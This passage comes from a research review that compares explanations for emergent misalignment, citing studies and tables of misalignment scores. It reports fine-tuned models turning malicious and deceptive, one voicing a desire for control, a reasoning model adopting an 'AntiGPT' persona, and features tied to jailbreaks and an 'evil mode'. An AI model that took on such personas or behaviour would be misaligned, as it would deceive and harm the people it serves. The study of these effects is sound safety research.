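Giordani computed gradients for 400 insecure and 400 educational examples, measuring how each would change the weights in the post-trained model's final attention layer. After subtracting the average gradient, Giordani found that gradients from the same dataset tended to point in similar directions, while those from different datasets were often at right angles or pointed in opposite directions. Giordani concludes that the two framings give conflicting training signals, and that the insecure one can actively reverse alignment.

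Much of the opposition comes from subtracting the average. Suppose two gradients are (10, 1) and (10, −1). They point almost the same way, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. Their average is (10, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which are exact opposites. With two groups of equal size, the group averages are always opposite after this step. The analysis can therefore show that the framing makes a consistent difference, but not that the original gradients opposed each other.

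Nadaf's measurements suggest that the difference is small, at least in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. They show how the first training step on each dataset would change the model's preference for misaligned over aligned answers to unrelated questions. Across 75 groups of prompts, the two datasets' effects had a correlation of 0.99. Both steps pushed toward misaligned answers on average, and the step on the insecure framing pushed about 7 percent harder. A step on ordinary harmless chat pointed toward misaligned answers slightly more than a step on insecure code did.

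Even if the gradients were truly opposite, that would not favour the return view over its rivals. It would show that the model's training depends on the apparent intent behind the code, which the selection view also predicts. To study the separate question of where the model ends up, Giordani examined the network's internals.

### Projection onto the post-training direction

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called activations. For each layer, Giordani averaged the post-trained model's activations and the base model's activations separately on the insecure-code examples, then subtracted one average from the other to find the direction in which post-training had moved that layer. Giordani then measured how far along this direction each of the three models lay. The derivative stayed close to the post-trained model in the early layers,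 but from about layer 30 onward it shifted toward the base model, on harmless and toxic text as well as on code.

This measurement effectively gives a return share for each layer, but no residual. The projection discards any movement off the line between the two earlier models, however large. Giordani's activations for one answer at one layer contain 5,120 × 64 = 327,680 numbers, which the projection reduces to one. The hypothetical derivative F2, which lost refusals and gained hostility, would appear on such a plot as about halfway back to its base.

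The same activations would have been enough to calculate the residual. With I, B and F now standing for the three models' activations, Pythagoras's theorem gives

residual² = |F − I|² − r²|B − I|²

and a small value would have been strong evidence for a return. The slide itself is probably real, since a random change in so many dimensions would barely register on one chosen axis. Some of what post-training did to the later layers has gone. How much of the derivative's total change this accounts for is unknown.

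Giordani's last experiment addresses why training on code should affect conversation. It finds the main directions in which the post-trained model's activations differ from the base model's, separately for insecure code and toxic answers. The second direction for code closely matched the first for toxic answers. If post-training suppresses both kinds of output through one mechanism, then damaging that mechanism by training on insecure code would affect everything else it suppresses. This is a reasonable explanation for why the effect is so broad, but the comparison doesn't include the fine-tuned model, so it doesn't show that such damage happened.

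Giordani replaced the toxic answers with refusals, found the same direction with its sign reversed, and took this as further support. But the sign of a direction found by singular value decomposition, the method used, is arbitrary, so a strong negative match means the same as a strong positive one. The shared direction could therefore have more to do with the questions, which were the same in both sets, than with whether the answers were harmful.

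### The "lowered inhibitions" reading

*Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned*, a March 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, gave a less technical version of the return view. It describes a copy of GPT-4o fine-tuned on the same insecure code with the same settings. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the model proposed mandatory kindness and a global network of empathy centres. It also played a drunk convincingly. When a user described herself as Muslim and asked what it thought of God, it answered partly in the first person, "As a Muslim, I", as if continuing her text. It returned nothing for some prompts.

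The researchers felt that they were talking to an older model, such as the original GPT-3. They suggested that OpenAI's post-training works like a superego and that the fine-tuning had broken it, leaving the model uninhibited but not evil. To test this, they chose prompts that they expected people and GPT-4o to answer differently. Some asked about God on behalf of devout followers of five religions, including the fictional Jedi. Others asked the model to act drunk or to say what excited it most. They collected 100 responses from the original model and from the fine-tuned one, then asked an unmodified GPT-4o to estimate how likely it was that a human had written each response. The fine-tuned model's answers scored far higher, with a significant difference for every religion except Jedi.

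However, a model can sound human without resembling a base model. A fine-tuned model that had settled on one spiteful human character would also score high on this test. The researchers had no access to GPT-4o's base model, so they could not compare the fine-tuned model with it directly.

Evans objected in the comments that the most important comparison, with the secure and educational models, was missing. His team had already reported that all the fine-tuned models, including the well-behaved ones, were less coherent than GPT-4o. If a model trained on secure code also sounds more human, then sounding more human can't explain the misalignment. He suggested testing whether the insecure model is more like a base model than the controls are.

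The post lists this problem among its unexplained cases. The secure model loses coherence without becoming misaligned, so, according to the post, the superego can't be a single thing that always breaks in the same way. The post also has no explanation for why misalignment rises when the model has to answer in Python or in JSON, a format for structured data.

The hardest case to explain was an experiment by Betley and colleagues. They told a model to be evil and to continue lists of numbers, then fine-tuned another model on the lists, leaving out the instruction to be evil. The lists contained many numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. The second model became misaligned too, at least when questions were formatted like the training data. It's hard to see why lists of numbers would break a model's inhibitions in general. It seems more natural to think that the model picked up a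 hint about the character of whoever wrote them.

### Refusals, and models with less to lose

Schreiber and Goldstein later made part of the comparison Evans had asked for. They tested the starting model, a secure derivative and an insecure one on the same measures, but did not compare GPT-4o with its base model. Higher scores are better in every row.

| Test of GPT-4o | Starting model (%) | After secure code (%) | After insecure code (%) |
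|---|---|---|---|
| Deception, accuracy | 51.4 | 50.0 | 26.9 |
| TruthfulQA, accuracy | 75.5 | 83.0 | 63.5 |
| Alignment score on 240 sentence completions | 91.8 | 90.4 | 77.0 |
| Machiavelli, conduct in text games | 84.6 | 80.8 | 66.9 |
| StrongREJECT, refusals of harmful requests | 99.0 | 99.0 | 98.1 |

The insecure model became much less honest and less benevolent, but it refused harmful requests almost as often as before. Base models refuse little, so a model reverting to base-model behaviour should refuse much less often. Evans's team had found the same thing when they compared the insecure model with a jailbroken one, fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests, and saw that the two behaved very differently. The insecure model volunteered malicious opinions but still turned down dangerous requests, so its fine-tuning had not simply removed its safeguards.

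If fine-tuning caused misalignment by removing safety training, it should not misalign models that never had any. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, tested this at OpenAI with a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, which had learned to answer every request. It scored 7 percent on their misalignment measure before fine-tuning, because of a few narrow problems. After training on incorrect advice, it became about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary GPT-4o did. They trace the effect to internal features that represent misaligned characters, which is a form of the selection view. A supporter of the return view could answer that the helpful-only model had still had a lot of post-training, and that fine-tuning could have eroded its general assistant manner.

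A return to base-model behaviour cannot explain misalignment in base models themselves, which have no post-training to lose. Evans reported that base models trained on insecure code also became misaligned, and more so than post-trained models under the same test. His team had to format the questions like the coding data because the base models otherwise replied only with code. Schreiber and Goldstein's results are less clear. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base and Qwen3-30B-Base were significantly more misaligned after insecure code than after secure code in one training run, but not in the other. If the effect in base models is real, insecure code can move a model away from its pretraining prior and toward malice, and a return to that prior cannot be the whole explanation for post-trained models either.

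One of Schreiber and Goldstein's results does look like erosion of existing alignment, and they describe it as consistent with that. Models that started out better aligned lost more during insecure training, with a correlation of −0.60 between initial alignment and the change. In an appendix, however, they report that initial alignment did not predict the gap between insecure and secure training (−0.15, not significant). Well-aligned models thus seem to lose more in any fine-tuning, perhaps partly because they have more to lose, but the damage specific to insecure code does not seem to depend on initial alignment.

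### Comparing base models and derivatives question by question

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (June 2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues compared misaligned fine-tunes directly with their base models. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct with LoRA on insecure code, risky financial advice, bad medical advice and answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. They asked the fine-tunes and the base models the same questions, 50 or 100 times each, and had another model rate every answer from 0 (harmful) to 100 (harmless).

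For each pairing, a Wilcoxon signed-rank test checks whether one model scores consistently higher or lower than the other on the same questions, and a Pearson correlation checks whether the questions that bring out harmful answers in one model also do so in the other. The table gives the share of derivatives with a significant result (p < 0.01) for their average scores.

| Questions | Derivatives tested | Scores differ from base model | Scores correlate with base model | Average correlation |
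|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 from the original experiment | 16 | 31% | 0% | 0.28 |
| 1,414 general user questions | 5 | 60% | 60% | 0.30 |
| 320 about harmful topics | 7 | 100% | 86% | 0.30 |

On the two larger sets, most derivatives differed from their base models. The spread of scores across repeated answers usually differed too, and its correlation was weaker, at about 0.2. Different averages don't rule out a partial return, since a derivative halfway back would still score higher than its base model. The weak correlations are harder to reconcile with a return. In the scores Zhang and colleagues print in full, the starting model gets between 97 and 100 on every question. If a derivative of such a model had moved the same fraction of the way back to its base on every question, its losses would be proportional to the base model's shortfalls, and the correlation would be close to 1 apart from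 noise. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for only about 9 percent of the variation between questions.

Even that much need not come from a return to base-model behaviour. Some questions, such as how to make money fast, may draw harmful answers from any model that gives harmful answers at all. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future work use a base model from a different family as a control. They also tried to predict the derivatives' scores from the activations each question produced before fine-tuning. The base model's activations explained 27 to 48 percent of the variation and the starting model's explained 22 to 52 percent. The starting model gave the better prediction in four of six comparisons, whereas the base model should have done so if the derivatives were reverting to it.

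The full scores are for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B trained on insecure code, the combination Giordani studied. They cover eight questions in three formats: plain, with a JSON answer, and in a template that resembles a coding task. The return shares below are calculated from the published averages.

| Questions | Starting model | Base model | Derivative | Return share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight plain questions, average | 99.5 | 87.6 | 90.5 | 0.76 |
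| Eight in JSON, average | 99.6 | 87.9 | 97.5 | 0.18 |
| Eight in code template, average | 100.0 | 97.9 | 90.6 | 4.6 |
| "What is your wish?", plain | 100.0 | 89.8 | 77.8 | 2.2 |
| Gender roles, plain | 100.0 | 77.7 | 98.8 | 0.05 |
| "Enough of my husband", plain | 99.1 | 67.9 | 93.7 | 0.17 |
| Making a quick buck, code template | 100.0 | 95.7 | 73.7 | 6.2 |

The results on individual plain questions do not fit a return to the base model, although their average suggests the derivative has gone about three quarters of the way back. The base model did worst on the question about gender roles and the one from a user who has had enough of her husband, and the derivative was nearly harmless on both. The derivative did worst when asked for a wish or for ways to make money. It also scored below the base model on all eight questions in the code template, where the base model was almost harmless,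 and above it on all eight in JSON.

Treating the 24 questions as 24 traits gives a return share of 0.31. The derivative moved about 50 points in total, with a residual of about 46, compared with roughly 9 to 12 from sampling noise alone. The starting model was already near the maximum, so almost any change had to be downward, toward the base model's lower scores. Even the 0.31 is therefore not evidence of a special pull toward the base model. A derivative that lost 6.8 points on every question would have the same average score as the real one and a higher return share, 0.38.

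These figures come from one derivative, and most of the others resembled their base models somewhat more. The base model's scores are also uncertain, because Zhang and colleagues presented the questions to it in a "Question: … Answer: …" format. If that format made its answers more helpful than usual, the base model is more harmful than the table suggests, and the derivative overshoots it by less. But the error would have to be very uneven to make the two patterns of answers match.

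Single averages hide differences of this kind in other models too. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment had very different profiles, so a return to the base model can't be inferred from the overall rate alone. The study did not include pretrained-only models, so its results can't be used to calculate a return share.

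One of Zhang and colleagues' less prominent results gives the return view better support. Their chemistry data came in two versions, one with the forum's most upvoted answers and one with the most downvoted. The downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the upvoted ones also caused some. The erosion of post-training explains the misalignment from upvoted answers, but the selection view has no obvious explanation for it, because good chemistry answers do not suggest a malicious author.

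## The case that new training data selects a different character

On the selection view, a fine-tuned model moves toward the kind of person its training examples suggest, and the base model's mixture of characters does not have to return. A programmer who slips security flaws into someone else's code is probably careless or malicious, while one who writes the same flaws because a teacher asked for them is being helpful. That would explain why training on insecure code misaligned GPT-4o only when the user in the examples had not asked for the flaws.

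### The persona selection model

The fullest statement of this view is the persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues published at Anthropic in February 2026. It concerns the Assistant, the speaker who answers the user in a dialogue. In a base model, this speaker could be helpful, rude or manipulative. According to the theory, each post-training example raises the probability of the versions of the Assistant that would have given the desired answer and lowers that of the others, and later fine-tuning works the same way. Marks and colleagues therefore advise developers to judge a training answer by asking what they would think of a person who gave it.

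Some of the examples involve no malice. A model trained to use archaic names for birds then answered other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, saying, for instance, that the United States has 38 states. The return view has trouble explaining this, because a base model's ordinary output is overwhelmingly modern, and returning to it would not make a model answer as if it were the 1880s. Archaic bird names, however, are good evidence that a text's author lived in an earlier period.

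Anthropic's full text also describes a stricter claim, that fine-tuning amounts to conditioning a probability distribution on the training examples, but calls it somewhat too strong. In one study it cites, models struggled to learn unfamiliar ciphers, which suggests that post-training mostly draws out existing abilities. In another, small models seemed to learn hard chess puzzles from scratch. The strict claim is still useful because it is precise enough to use in calculations.

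### An example with three characters

A simple formula expresses the strict claim, with an exponent λ that allows for forgetting:

P(persona) ∝ prior × (post-training evidence)^λ × new evidence

The prior is the character's probability in the base model. The evidence terms measure how well each character predicts the training answers compared with the others. Only their ratios matter, because the last step divides each product by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1. Post-training has its full effect when λ is 1 and none when λ is 0, in which case the model returns to its prior if there is no new evidence.

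In the following invented example, a model can speak as an assistant, an ordinary writer or a malicious character.

| | Assistant | Ordinary writer | Malicious character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior (base model) | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Post-training evidence | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1 |
| New evidence | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 10 |
| Starting model (λ = 1, no new evidence) | 0.992 | 0.008 | 0.000 |
| Forgetting alone (λ = 0.2) | 0.311 | 0.664 | 0.025 |
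| New evidence alone (λ = 1) | 0.146 | 0.124 | 0.730 |
| Forgetting and new evidence (λ = 0.2) | 0.000 | 0.026 | 0.974 |

For the starting model, the products for the assistant, the ordinary writer and the malicious character are 100, 0.85 and 0.005, so the assistant has almost all the probability. Forgetting shrinks the post-training evidence from 1,000, 1 and 0.1 to about 3.98, 1 and 0.63. The products become 0.398, 0.85 and 0.032, making the ordinary writer the most probable. If the model instead forgets nothing and receives the new evidence, the products are 0.01, 0.0085 and 0.05, and the malicious character has nearly three quarters of the total.

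Elasticity and selection are the two limits of this formula. In pure elasticity, λ falls and the new data favours no character over another. In pure selection, λ stays at 1 and the new data causes all of the change. If we treat the three probabilities as traits, pure elasticity gives a return share of 0.77 and a residual of 0.02, while pure selection gives a return share of 0.59 and a residual of 0.86.

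Post-training counted most heavily against the malicious character in the example, so that character's share grows as λ falls, but it can't exceed the 5 percent it had in the base model. Real models could be tested against this limit. If a derivative is more malicious than its base model in the same context, something other than forgetting must have made it so. Forgetting can still amplify the effect of new evidence. Lowering λ to 0.2 raises the malicious character's share after the same new evidence from 73 to 97 percent, because less of the evidence for the assistant remains to outweigh it.

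The formula poorly predicts how much fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour. The new evidence favours the malicious character over the assistant by 100,000 to 1, which requires each of the 6,000 training answers to be only 0.2 percent more probable from the malicious character. Real insecure code is surely stronger evidence than that, so strict conditioning would leave the assistant with practically no chance. Yet the fine-tuned GPT-4o still gave normal answers most of the time. The order of training matters too. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 insecure programs, and reduced its misalignment score to 0.1 percent by training it on 120 secure ones. If every example counted equally regardless of order, each secure program would need to be about fifty times as informative as an insecure one. A realistic version of the formula would therefore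 have to discount all earlier evidence, including earlier fine-tuning.

### A feature for misaligned characters

If fine-tuning selects a character, the network should already contain a representation of that character, and fine-tuning should make it more active. Wang and colleagues looked for one with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many features, few of which are active at once. Each feature is a direction in activation space. They trained the autoencoder on activations from GPT-4o's base model as it processed pretraining text, and obtained 2.1 million features. They then applied it to the finished GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice.

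The team ranked the features by how much their activity had risen and tested the top 1,000 by steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the activations while the model writes. The feature that controlled misalignment most strongly responds to the speech of morally questionable characters. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a summary of the same study, gives examples of text that activates it, including a transcript of German airmen joking about an attack on a crowded market square. Adding this "toxic persona" feature to the original GPT-4o made it give malicious answers. Subtracting it almost eliminated misalignment in models trained on insecure code, but reduced it less in models trained on bad legal advice. Several of the other features that strongly affected misalignment represent sarcasm.

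This is good evidence that misalignment involves a character the base model could already represent. It is weaker evidence that misalignment involves nothing else, because an autoencoder trained on a base model is poorly suited to detecting features that later training creates. The result also does not rule out damage to the whole repertoire of characters, which *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* proposes as an additional effect.

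*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The researchers fine-tuned each model on either harmful or sound answers about medicine, law and security. After training on harmful answers, the models gave misaligned answers 17 to 35 percent of the time, compared with at most 0.4 percent after training on sound ones. The activation of features for jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions), sarcasm and manipulation had risen. The researchers then steered each model with about 30 hand-picked features, a fifth of which caused misalignment. Steering Gemma 3 27B with a feature that responds to attempts to put an assistant into an "evil" mode produced misaligned answers 62 percent of the time. Randomly chosen features whose activation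 had also risen almost never caused misalignment.

The theory fits less well with the finding that how much a feature rose during fine-tuning did not predict how much misalignment that feature could cause. Most of the features that changed were about things like conversation structure, so a rise in a persona feature is only a small part of what fine-tuning does to a model.

### Different data, different misbehaviour

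Wang and colleagues also found that models trained on insecure code were more likely than models trained on bad advice to mention a desire for control or to violate privacy, but less likely to give users harmful advice. Models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more satirical or absurd answers than models trained on subtly wrong advice, and showed more activity in a feature for sarcasm in fiction. Training on subtly wrong advice instead activated a feature for understatement.

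Schreiber and Goldstein similarly suggest that GPT-4o did so badly on their deception test after fine-tuning on insecure code because handing over flawed code without disclosing the flaws may be closer to deception than to misbehaviour in general. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about individual questions. Fine-tuning one starting model on different narrow datasets gave clearly different scores on at least some questions, which would not happen if the model's prior alone determined the outcome.

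These differences are evidence against the view that drift is purely a return to pretraining priors, but they do not show that the new data selects a whole character. A model trained to give bad advice might give more of it only because training reinforced that specific behaviour.

Results from reinforcement learning make practice alone a less convincing explanation. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded wrong advice or insecure code. The model received only scores, so it had no sample answers to imitate. It still became misaligned, and its written reasoning sometimes referred to another identity, such as a "bad boy persona" or "AntiGPT". Rewarding wrong answers would favour any character that gives them, and the base model could already produce many such characters.

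Reinforcement learning also had a stronger effect on models with little safety training to lose. After supervised fine-tuning, the helpful-only GPT-4o was about as misaligned as the ordinary version, but after reinforcement learning, a helpful-only o3-mini was substantially more misaligned than its safety-trained counterpart. Wang and colleagues suggest that the starting model's behaviour matters more in reinforcement learning because the model trains on its own answers. In the formula's terms, weaker post-training evidence against the malicious character would make it easier to select. The comparison is imperfect because the helpful-only o3-mini still refused some requests.

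### The assistant feature

Training on bad advice also makes some of a model's features less active. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (Dupré la Tour, 2025) examined these features. The one that weakened most, compared with control models, responds to clear explanatory writing on the web. In chats, it is most active at the marker that opens the assistant's reply. Dupré la Tour calls it the assistant persona feature. Using steering to restore it reduced misalignment to below 1 percent in every misaligned model tested, without making the answers incoherent.

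This supports the return view on an important point. Emergent misalignment involves weakening something that post-training had strengthened, and restoring it is enough to stop most of the bad behaviour. Vetter and colleagues similarly found that features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity weakened in the open models they studied.

But a remedy can work without showing what caused the problem. In the invented example, suppose someone multiplies the assistant's weight by 1,000 after the new evidence has selected the malicious character. The assistant's probability rises from 15 to 99 percent, even though the model had forgotten nothing. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, raising one character's probability lowers the others' combined probability, whatever had made them likely.

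The opposite intervention, subtracting the features that protect against misalignment from the original GPT-4o, is more informative. Dupré la Tour found that subtracting many of the most protective features did little to make the model misaligned. When he subtracted the assistant feature, another model described the answers as "creative, abstract, and whimsical". The invented example is similar. If the assistant is removed from the starting model, the ordinary writer gets 99.4 percent of the remaining probability and the malicious character 0.6 percent. Losing the assistant makes room for other characters, but something else must raise the malicious one's probability before it dominates. Dupré la Tour accordingly describes the misaligned-persona features as driving misalignment and the assistant features as protecting against it. He speculates that adopting any new persona involves suppressing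 the default one, in which case the selection view would also predict the loss of the assistant.

Wang and colleagues also report that GPT-4o became slightly incoherent and slightly misaligned after only 5 to 10 steps of fine-tuning on harmless human-written data. The selection view does not easily explain this result. Like the misalignment that followed upvoted chemistry answers, it looks more like erosion than the selection of a different character.

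### Where the characters come from

Nadaf tested whether misalignment depends on a representation of character that exists before fine-tuning. He ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the same answers twice, first after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and then after one describing the speaker as cautious. Because the answers were identical, the difference in activations reflected the speaker's described character. Across four unrelated subject areas, these differences lay largely along the same few directions.

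When Nadaf removed these directions from the activations throughout a harmful fine-tune, misaligned answers fell from 27.7 percent to zero. Removing random directions had no such effect. Adding the persona directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, made as many as 45.4 percent of its answers misaligned. However, removing them during fine-tuning also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour in its training data. The experiment therefore shows that this representation can produce misalignment, but not that it causes the narrow behaviour to generalise.

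Nadaf's test of varied data addresses that question more directly. Spreading a fixed number of bad examples over four domains caused more broad misalignment than he could explain by combining the separate weight changes or by the variety of the data alone. This makes sense if the examples are evidence about a speaker. Someone who gives dangerous medical advice may only be bad at medicine, but someone who also gives dangerous financial and sports advice is more likely to be reckless in general.

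A stricter prediction failed. Nadaf reasons that if a model can freely change its estimate of the speaker, then moving its weights along the persona directions should barely affect its loss. He found instead that the loss curved about seven times as sharply along those directions as along random ones. Selecting a character may therefore be possible but harder than the strict theory suggests.

Nadaf studied a post-trained model, so he could not say whether pretraining had created the directions he found. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) helps answer that question. It extracted directions for character traits from early pretraining checkpoints and found that they still steered the same traits after post-training. Post-training mainly changed how strongly the traits appeared, and most of the suppression happened during a form of preference training.

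A narrow bad habit would satisfy the training data, yet models often adopt a whole character. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that models can learn the narrow habit by itself, but that the general solution is more stable and more efficient. If the base model already has a compact representation of a malicious speaker, strengthening that representation may require less change than learning to be malicious only about medicine.

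Fine-tuning on stories does not reliably bring out the characters that may have come from them. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated their harmful features and found many tales of villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on requests and responses that a language model had written from the same content did. They conclude that the response format or the machine-written phrasing matters. On the selection view, format could matter because a villainous reply to a user is evidence about the Assistant, whereas a story about a villain is evidence of a novelist. Zhang and colleagues' chemistry data supports this explanation, because people wrote the answers and training on them still caused some misalignment.

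### What a base model says when asked

The return view holds only if the base model contains enough bad behaviour to account for what appears after fine-tuning. This issue came up in the comments on *Will any crap cause emergent misalignment*, a LessWrong post about a small OpenAI model fine-tuned on crude but mostly harmless answers involving excrement. One reader suggested that the training had made the model unlearn its safety mechanisms. Another doubted this, because recent base models are trained on so much chatbot output that they can already write like a polite assistant.

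To illustrate the point, the commenter put some of the standard misalignment questions to DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, either in chat markup or inside Python code that called a chatbot over the internet. The base model's suggestions for making a quick buck were freelancing, selling unwanted items and online surveys, and its answer when offered one wish was peace and understanding. In a sample of about 30 answers, one contained a wish to kill the president, and another contained a garbled code comment about destroying humans.

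The commenter picked each published example from two to ten candidates, mostly to avoid strange formatting, so the examples don't measure how often the base model misbehaves. They do agree with Zhang and colleagues' scores, in which a Qwen base model was mostly harmless on similar questions. Both results suggest that the assistant's prior of 0.10 in the invented example is too low for a modern base model in a chat. If the prior were 0.90, a model that forgot all of its post-training would still be a polite assistant nine times out of ten. An older base model, trained before chatbot transcripts were common on the web, might behave quite differently.

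The commenter proposed almost the reverse of unlearning. The model predicts so confidently how assistants talk that strange training answers are strong evidence that the speaker is not a normal assistant. Abandoning the assistant entirely would be a very large change after so much post-training. Shifting to the "evil version of ChatGPT" that people try to elicit with jailbreaks is a smaller change that still fits the data. The features found at OpenAI and in the open models are consistent with this proposal, since the most powerful ones respond to such jailbreaks.

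The commenter also worried that two opposite premises could both seem to predict emergent misalignment. This is a reasonable worry, because almost any bad answer can be attributed to some bad character after the fact, so insecure code and harmful advice are not very demanding tests. A better test would use data that suggests an unusual character who isn't evil.

### Swearing and other harmless oddities

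*Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* compares two copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one fine-tuned on profane answers and the other on the clean originals. To create the profane answers, the author had a language model add swear words to factual answers about Wikipedia topics without changing the content, then filtered out hostile or inaccurate rewrites, which left about 2,000.

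The profane model became gruff, somewhat selfish and less coherent. It said it would ban most fossil fuels if it ruled the world, and when offered a wish, it asked for an FBI file on the rock band The Doors. The automatic judge gave many such answers very low alignment scores, even when told to ignore bad language. The author reread the 75 worst-rated answers and found that only 10 seemed clearly malicious, though the model trained on clean text had produced none. Even the malicious answers sounded like an unpleasant person who swears a lot, not like the cartoon villain that fine-tuning on insecure code tends to produce.

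The selection view predicts this kind of difference. The profane and clean datasets covered similar topics in the same format, so a general loss of post-training should have affected both models similarly. However, the evidence comes from one small model, and one person who knew the hypothesis being tested made most of the ratings. Automatic misalignment rates for crude models are also probably too high because of the judge's bias.

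How badly a model predicts new data at first does not alone determine how misaligned it becomes. In the excrement experiment, the crude answers had an initial loss of about 6 nats (a unit of prediction error), compared with 3 for ordinary answers to the same questions, and they caused more misalignment. That fits the simpler explanation that odd data changes a model more because the model predicts it badly at first. But when another reader rewrote the crude answers in the language of mystical oneness, the initial loss was even higher, about 7, and the model did not become as misaligned. The differences were small, and Evans pointed out in the same thread that harmless fine-tuning can produce 1 to 2 percent misaligned answers on these questions.

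### Similarity as an alternative explanation

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that personas are the wrong explanation. They fine-tuned six post-trained models on harmful data and tested them on 822 questions from real users. For each question, they measured how far the starting model's activations were from its average activations on the training prompts. The fine-tuned models tended to give more evil answers to questions closer to the training data, with an average rank correlation between distance and evilness of −0.73 over twelve combinations of model and dataset.

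Li and colleagues then compared fine-tuned models with models that had been instructed to be evil. In the fine-tuned models, evil answers were concentrated near the training data, with an average correlation of −0.75, compared with only −0.08 in the instructed models. They conclude that emergent misalignment is not a general switch to an evil persona. They also found that rewriting the same content as a coding task instead of a request for advice cut misalignment by about half on average.

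The correlations overstate how well distance predicts the answer to a single question, because they use averages over groups of up to 20 questions and the network layer that gave the best result. The figure for the evil instruction also hides wide variation between models, from −0.66 in Olmo to +0.69 in Gemma. Prompted personas can therefore show a strong correlation, but its direction differs between models.

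A bigger limitation is that distance can predict where a change will appear but not what it will be. The main measure uses only the prompts. Wang and colleagues paired the same user questions with correct answers in one dataset and incorrect answers in another. By that measure, every test question would be equally far from both datasets, yet only the incorrect answers caused broad misalignment. We still need to explain what the answers teach, whether or not the explanation mentions characters.

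Li and colleagues' results count against the idea that fine-tuning installs a single evil character that accounts for misaligned answers everywhere. In their most striking example, they identified a direction associated with misalignment in a version of Olmo trained on insecure code, then removed that direction from a misaligned version trained on bad medical advice. The second version's misaligned answers rose from 4.5 to 15.3 percent, so the two versions had not learned the same evil persona in the same internal form.

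In Marks and colleagues' theory, the Assistant remains a distribution over characters, and the context of a conversation can make one character more likely than another. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) gives a clear example. It trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conduct. The model passed the usual tests almost perfectly, but when a system prompt made the conversation look like a coding task, substantial misalignment returned on two of the eight questions.

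To cover such cases, the three-character formula would need separate evidence for different contexts and a rule for how much evidence from one context counts in another. Li and colleagues' distance measure could serve as that rule. Using it would make the selection view easier to test, because the view would then have to predict both which character a dataset suggests and which conversations that character appears in.

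## The case that fine-tuning produces values found in neither earlier model

The return and selection views both trace a derivative's values to the base model. The third view holds that fine-tuning can produce values found in neither the base model nor the starting model. It claims that drift is both arbitrary and new, and these claims need different evidence. Drift is arbitrary if nobody can predict its direction from the starting model and the training data. To count as new, it must produce dispositions that ordinary prompts can't draw from either earlier model. For example, a model that comes to favor owls after training on lists of numbers has drifted arbitrarily, but the result isn't new, since a base model can already write as an owl lover. If a training method damaged every model in the same way, and prompts couldn't produce that behavior in the earlier models, the drift would be new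 but predictable.

### Random change in many dimensions

The argument for arbitrary drift starts with the case where fine-tuning moves a model in a random direction. The cosine between that direction and the direction of the base model is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026), a study of search systems, derives that such cosines average zero in d dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. Their distribution is nearly a bell curve, so their average absolute value is about √(2/(πd)). That is 0.012 for d = 4,096, a common width for a language model's activations, and about 0.00001 for a model with 7 billion weights.

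The return share equals this cosine times the length of the derivative's move, divided by the distance from the starting model to the base model. In 4,096 dimensions, a random move as long as that distance would typically have a return share of about 0.01 in magnitude, and the share would be negative half the time. Almost all of the move would be residual. Undirected change should almost never lead to the base model, because it is only one of an enormous number of possible destinations.

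The argument is much weaker when only a few traits are measured. The average absolute value of the cosine is 0.29 with eight traits and 0.5 with three, so random drift can produce a sizeable return share by chance. If a model starts with near-perfect safety scores, those scores can barely improve. When all eight traits can only get worse and every mix of losses is equally likely, two unrelated changes have an average cosine of 0.68. A high cosine on a few safety scores is therefore weak evidence that two changes have anything in common.

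Random changes to the weights also fail to explain why derivatives become less safe. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 to the weights of Qwen2.5-7B. The model's average safety score on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, stayed at 0.9 or higher.

### Why safety loss is not random

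Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, turn the geometric intuition into a null model, a baseline that real fine-tuning can be checked against. They take an aligned model with n weights and move it a small distance η in a random direction. The expected loss of alignment is

η² Tr(F) / 2n

where F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much small changes to the weights alter the model's answers, and Tr(F) is its total sensitivity over all directions. If alignment depends on only d sensitive directions, about d/n of the squared length of a random move falls among them. With a billion weights and 1,000 sensitive directions, that is one part in a million, so harmless fine-tuning should be safe.

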